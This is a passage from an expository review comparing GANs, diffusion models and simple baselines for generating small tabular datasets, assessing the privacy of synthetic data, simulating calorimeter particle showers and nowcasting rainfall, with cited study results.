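Kindji and colleagues' datasets averaged 80,000 rows, but a medical study may have only a few hundred. In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) cut eight public datasets down to sizes between 200 and 20,000 rows. He fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance and gave each tunable generator up to 20 tuning trials. The scores below are for Adult, a census dataset. Each score is the share of pairs, one positive case and one negative, in which a model trained on the synthetic rows ranks the positive case higher, so guessing would score 0.5.

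| Training rows | CTGAN | TVAE | TabDDPM | Better SMOTE variant | Real rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.536 | 0.819 | 0.834 | 0.841 | 0.855 |
| 1,000 | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| 10,000 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.909 |

With 200 rows, CTGAN scored between 0.51 and 0.64 across the eight datasets. These low scores may be partly due to the tuning, which chose batches larger than the whole training set on six of the datasets. Even with more data, in 23 of 24 combinations of dataset and model, the deep model never beat the best simple baseline by more than the variation between random seeds. The exception was TVAE on one dataset at 500 rows. On average, SMOTE took 0.1 seconds to fit, CTGAN 44 and TabDDPM 104, all on one processor core.

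Shrivastava also warns that the gap between the two best methods was smaller than the noise in 81% of the cases, so the data show only that the deep methods had no measurable advantage, not that the simple ones are better. The order changed on four datasets that were small to begin with. TabDDPM was best on one, TVAE was best on another and tied with SMOTE on a third, and CTGAN was best on none.

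Some recent work generates tables without training a neural generator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, give a large language model a summary of how the columns depend on one another, and the model writes a Python program that generates rows. Across 12 datasets and six measures, this method had the best average rank among ten methods, ahead of CTGAN, TabDDPM and SMOTE. CTGAN's rows stayed far from the training data but were less useful for prediction.

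The usual test also covers only the column that the model predicts. In *TabStruct*, Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025) illustrate this with a table of masses, distances and gravitational forces. SMOTE's rows did well on the standard measures but broke most of the physical laws that connect the columns. Jiang and colleagues propose a test that predicts each column in turn from all the others.

On tables, the ranking of methods depends on the measure. SMOTE does best on prediction and diffusion models do best on realism, so the GAN leads on neither. CTGAN's problems were much worse on small datasets, but it also trailed on the larger ones.

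### Do synthetic tables protect privacy?

Hospitals and banks want synthetic tables mainly because they can't share the real ones. Xu and colleagues argued that GANs have an advantage here because the generator never receives a real row directly, which makes it easier to train with a formal privacy guarantee. But the discriminator receives real rows, and its gradient can carry information about them to the generator.

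Many studies judge privacy by how far synthetic rows lie from real ones. Kotelnikov and colleagues found that TabDDPM's rows lay further from real rows than SMOTE's, and called them more suitable where privacy matters. Kindji and colleagues classed all their neural generators as safe on a measure of closeness to real rows. SMOTE fails such tests because its rows lie between real ones.

But passing them proves little. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic tables with *membership inference*, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular person's row was in the training data. The attacker trains many generators, half with the row and half without it, and a classifier learns how the row's presence changes the output. In seven of nine combinations of dataset and generator, including all three with CTGAN, every synthetic table passed the distance tests.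 Yet in most of the nine combinations, the attack did clearly better than chance on a large share of the 100 unusual rows it targeted, and for some rows it scored above 0.8 (0.5 is chance). Tables from diffusion models that passed the distance test also leaked membership information.

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify the rows used to train diffusion models. For models of single tables, the best attacks identified 25% of the training rows from the synthetic data alone and 46% with access to the model, while wrongly flagging 10% of the other rows. Random guessing with the same error rate would have identified 10% of the training rows. The competition did not include GANs, so it doesn't show whether they leak more or less training data than diffusion models.

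*Differential privacy* provably limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. It adds noise to the training so that including or leaving out that person barely changes the result. PATE-GAN applies this idea to a GAN. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six public implementations and found 19 privacy violations in the code. All six leaked more than intended, and none matched the usefulness reported in the original paper.

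Simpler private methods add noise to counts of small groups of columns, such as how many people have each combination of age band and occupation, and build a table that fits the noisy counts. *AIM* (2022) reports no known evidence that private GANs beat even basic methods of this type on tables. *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) says GANs are usually better suited to images and text, and that benchmarks support the count-based approach for tables.

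### Simulating particle showers

In particle physics, GANs are trained on data from a simulator, with the aim of replacing its slowest part. A *calorimeter* is a block of dense material and sensors that stops particles and measures their energy. An incoming electron or photon produces more particles, which produce still more, forming a *shower*. The standard program, Geant4, follows each particle through the material step by step.

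The number of particles grows with the energy. In a simplified picture, each particle splits into two with half the energy until they reach about 10 million electronvolts. A photon of 100 billion electronvolts then becomes roughly 10,000 particles, and the program has to track them all, although physicists need only the energy that each sensor cell records. Paganini, de Oliveira and Nachman (2017), in *CaloGAN*, call this tracking the most computationally demanding step in a typical simulation for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Their GAN skips the individual particles and generates the cell readings directly.

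CaloGAN models a simplified version of the calorimeter in ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments. The calorimeter has three layers, with grids of 3×96, 12×12 and 12×6 cells, so each shower consists of 504 numbers. The generator has a separate stream for each layer and passes information from one layer to the next, because a shower that deposits much of its energy early has less left for later layers. *Generative Models for Fast Calorimeter Simulation.LHCb case* (2018) explains that CaloGAN, unlike an ordinary convolutional network, uses a different filter at each position. This suits showers because their centre looks different from their edge.

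The discriminator also uses the physics of energy conservation. According to the review *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning in particle physics* (2024), it receives the three grids and the energy of the incoming particle. It classifies the shower as real or generated, and also compares the total energy in the grids with the requested amount. This comparison is a useful check because energy is conserved, apart from what leaks out of the back of the detector.

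CaloGAN generated showers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Geant4 on ordinary processors and up to about 100,000 times faster on a graphics processor. Paganini and colleagues tested the showers on measurements such as the energy in each layer and the share of empty cells. Good results on these measurements don't guarantee that the correlations between them are right, which matters when physicists combine many measurements to identify a particle.

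### From CaloGAN to the ATLAS experiment

ATLAS included GANs in AtlFast3, the fast simulation system it presented in 2021. The GAN component, FastCaloGAN, uses the WGAN-GP loss and consists of 300 small GANs, one for each combination of three particle types and 100 slices of the detector, so each network has only a narrow range of showers to learn. AtlFast3 uses the GANs mainly for hadrons, such as pions, at intermediate energies, where showers vary a great deal. A hand-built statistical model, which physicists could tune directly, covers most other cases, including electrons and photons.

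*CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 generators from many research groups on four datasets, with 368 to 40,500 cells per shower. The entries included GANs, variational autoencoders, diffusion and flow-matching models, and *normalising flows*, which turn random numbers into data through reversible steps and can therefore be trained by maximum likelihood. The organisers measured speed and model size, and assessed accuracy partly by training new classifiers to separate generated showers from Geant4's.

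The GANs and autoencoders were generally among the fastest entries, but a classifier could usually tell their showers apart from Geant4's more easily. Diffusion and flow-matching models came closer to Geant4, especially on the larger datasets, but took longer per shower. Normalising flows were a good compromise between speed and accuracy on the smaller datasets. Data size mattered less here than it did for tables, because Geant4 can always produce more training showers given more computing time. A GAN is attractive if speed matters most, but a poor choice if small errors in the shower shape could bias a measurement.

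### Can a generator add statistical information?

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that fast simulation depends on *amplification*, meaning that the generator can produce a set of showers that is much larger than its training set and closer to the true distribution.

A model can amplify its training data by adding an assumption, even though the generator receives no new observations. Suppose that 100 measurements follow a bell curve, and we want to know what share of such measurements lies more than two standard deviations above the average. The true share is 2.3%. Counting the measurements above that point gives a typical error of 1.5 percentage points, because only two or three lie there. Fitting a bell curve to all 100 and reading the share from the curve reduces the error to 0.9 points. Counting would need about 250 measurements to do as well, so the fit has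 amplified the data by a factor of 2.5.

The extra precision comes from assuming a bell curve. If the real distribution has a thicker tail, the fit gives the wrong share, and drawing a million samples from it produces a more precise estimate of that wrong share.

A neural network makes a weaker assumption, roughly that the distribution is smooth. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) showed on simple test distributions that this is enough for some amplification. In one test with 100 training points, described in the lecture notes *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a fit with the correct formula was worth about 500 points and a GAN about 300. The first 100 generated points were worth as much as 100 real ones, but the next 900 together were worth only another 100.

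Particle showers may allow larger gains. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) quotes a study in which a network trained on 1,000 showers generated up to a million, and these matched the performance of up to 50,000 Geant4 showers on several distributions and their correlations. The paper also proposes a theoretical limit on such gains, which depends on how finely the data can resolve a distribution.

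A generator's amplification factor depends on the quantity being measured, as *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (2025) points out. A generator may reproduce average energies better than its training set and still get rare, extreme showers wrong. Searches for new particles often depend on such rare events, so physicists have to test the generator on the quantities their analysis uses. Imperfect training also limits the generator's accuracy, however many showers it produces.

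### Forecasting rain with two discriminators

*Nowcasting* predicts rain over the next two hours or so. Established systems such as PySTEPS estimate the wind from recent radar maps and move the current rain with it. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) say in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* that this works poorly when new storms form. Earlier neural networks learned directly from radar records, but they minimised the error at each point, which blurred uncertain storms into a wide area of light rain.

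Ravuri and colleagues, of DeepMind, worked with the UK's weather service and trained a GAN on British radar maps with a resolution of one kilometre. The generator receives four maps covering the last 20 minutes and produces 18 maps for the next 90, and new random numbers give a different possible future. Its training objective has three parts:

- A spatial discriminator judges individual maps, which penalises blur.
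- A temporal discriminator applies three-dimensional convolutions to the sequence of maps, which penalises rain that jumps or flickers from one map to the next.
- A reconstruction term compares the average of six generated forecasts with the rain that actually fell, and gives heavy rain more weight.

The last term applies to the average of several forecasts, so each forecast can stay sharp while their average stays near the truth.

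In a blind test, more than 50 professional forecasters ranked the GAN against PySTEPS and a neural network without a discriminator. They put the GAN first for accuracy and usefulness in 89% of cases.

The numerical scores were closer. One of them, the *critical success index*, is the number of hits, or places where the model correctly forecast rain above some threshold, divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. The GAN scored about the same as the neural networks without a discriminator, and all of them beat PySTEPS. A blurry forecast can score higher on this index than a sharp one. If a storm covers ten squares of the map, a sharp forecast of the right size that lies half off target has five hits, five misses and five false alarms, so it scores 5/15, or 0.33. A blurry forecast that covers all ten squares and ten others scores 10/20, or 0.5, though it doubles the size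 of the storm.

The forecasters preferred the GAN's maps, and its advantage showed up on a measure of fine detail, though not on every measure. After 90 minutes, the maps from the two networks without a discriminator were only as detailed as maps with squares of 16 and 32 kilometres, while the GAN's detail stayed close to that of real radar. All the networks learned from the same radar records, so the sharper maps come from the discriminators, not from more data.

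### What came after the rainfall model

Some later systems kept the discriminator. Researchers at Tsinghua University and China's weather service published one of them, NowcastNet, in 2023. One network, which follows a physical equation, first predicts how the rain moves and grows, and a generator trained against a discriminator then adds fine detail. When 62 Chinese forecasters compared NowcastNet with other systems, including DeepMind's GAN, they ranked it first in 71% of cases.

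Others switched to diffusion. In 2023, a group led by MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, compared a diffusion model with DeepMind's GAN. The diffusion model was more stable and took less computation to train, but it was slower to run. Its forecasts were more accurate overall, though results were mixed for predicting whether rain would exceed a given threshold. Its clearest advantage was the variety of its forecasts, which matters because a set of near-identical forecasts makes the weather look more certain than it is.

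For global forecasts up to 15 days ahead, Google DeepMind also chose diffusion. Its model GenCast, published in 2024, beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97% of the quantities tested. The company's next model, FGN, in 2025, dropped diffusion as well and trained on the *continuous ranked probability score*, a standard measure of forecasts:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

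Here *y* is what happened, and *X* and *X′* are two independent forecasts from the same model. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards spread, and lower scores are better. If 0 and 1 millimetres of rain are equally likely, a model that always forecasts the average, 0.5, scores 0.5. A model that forecasts 0 half the time and 1 half the time scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Like a discriminator, the score penalises averaging, but it is a fixed formula, so training has no second network that can overpower the generator or get stuck in a cycle with it.

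The formula compares one location at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a whole map is coherent. FGN compensates by using one small set of random numbers to vary the entire global forecast, which pushes the network to change distant places together.

GANs are still used when a specialised team needs to generate many samples with little compute, as in the 2026 climate scenario generator for insurers. One obstacle in that project was the small number of training maps.
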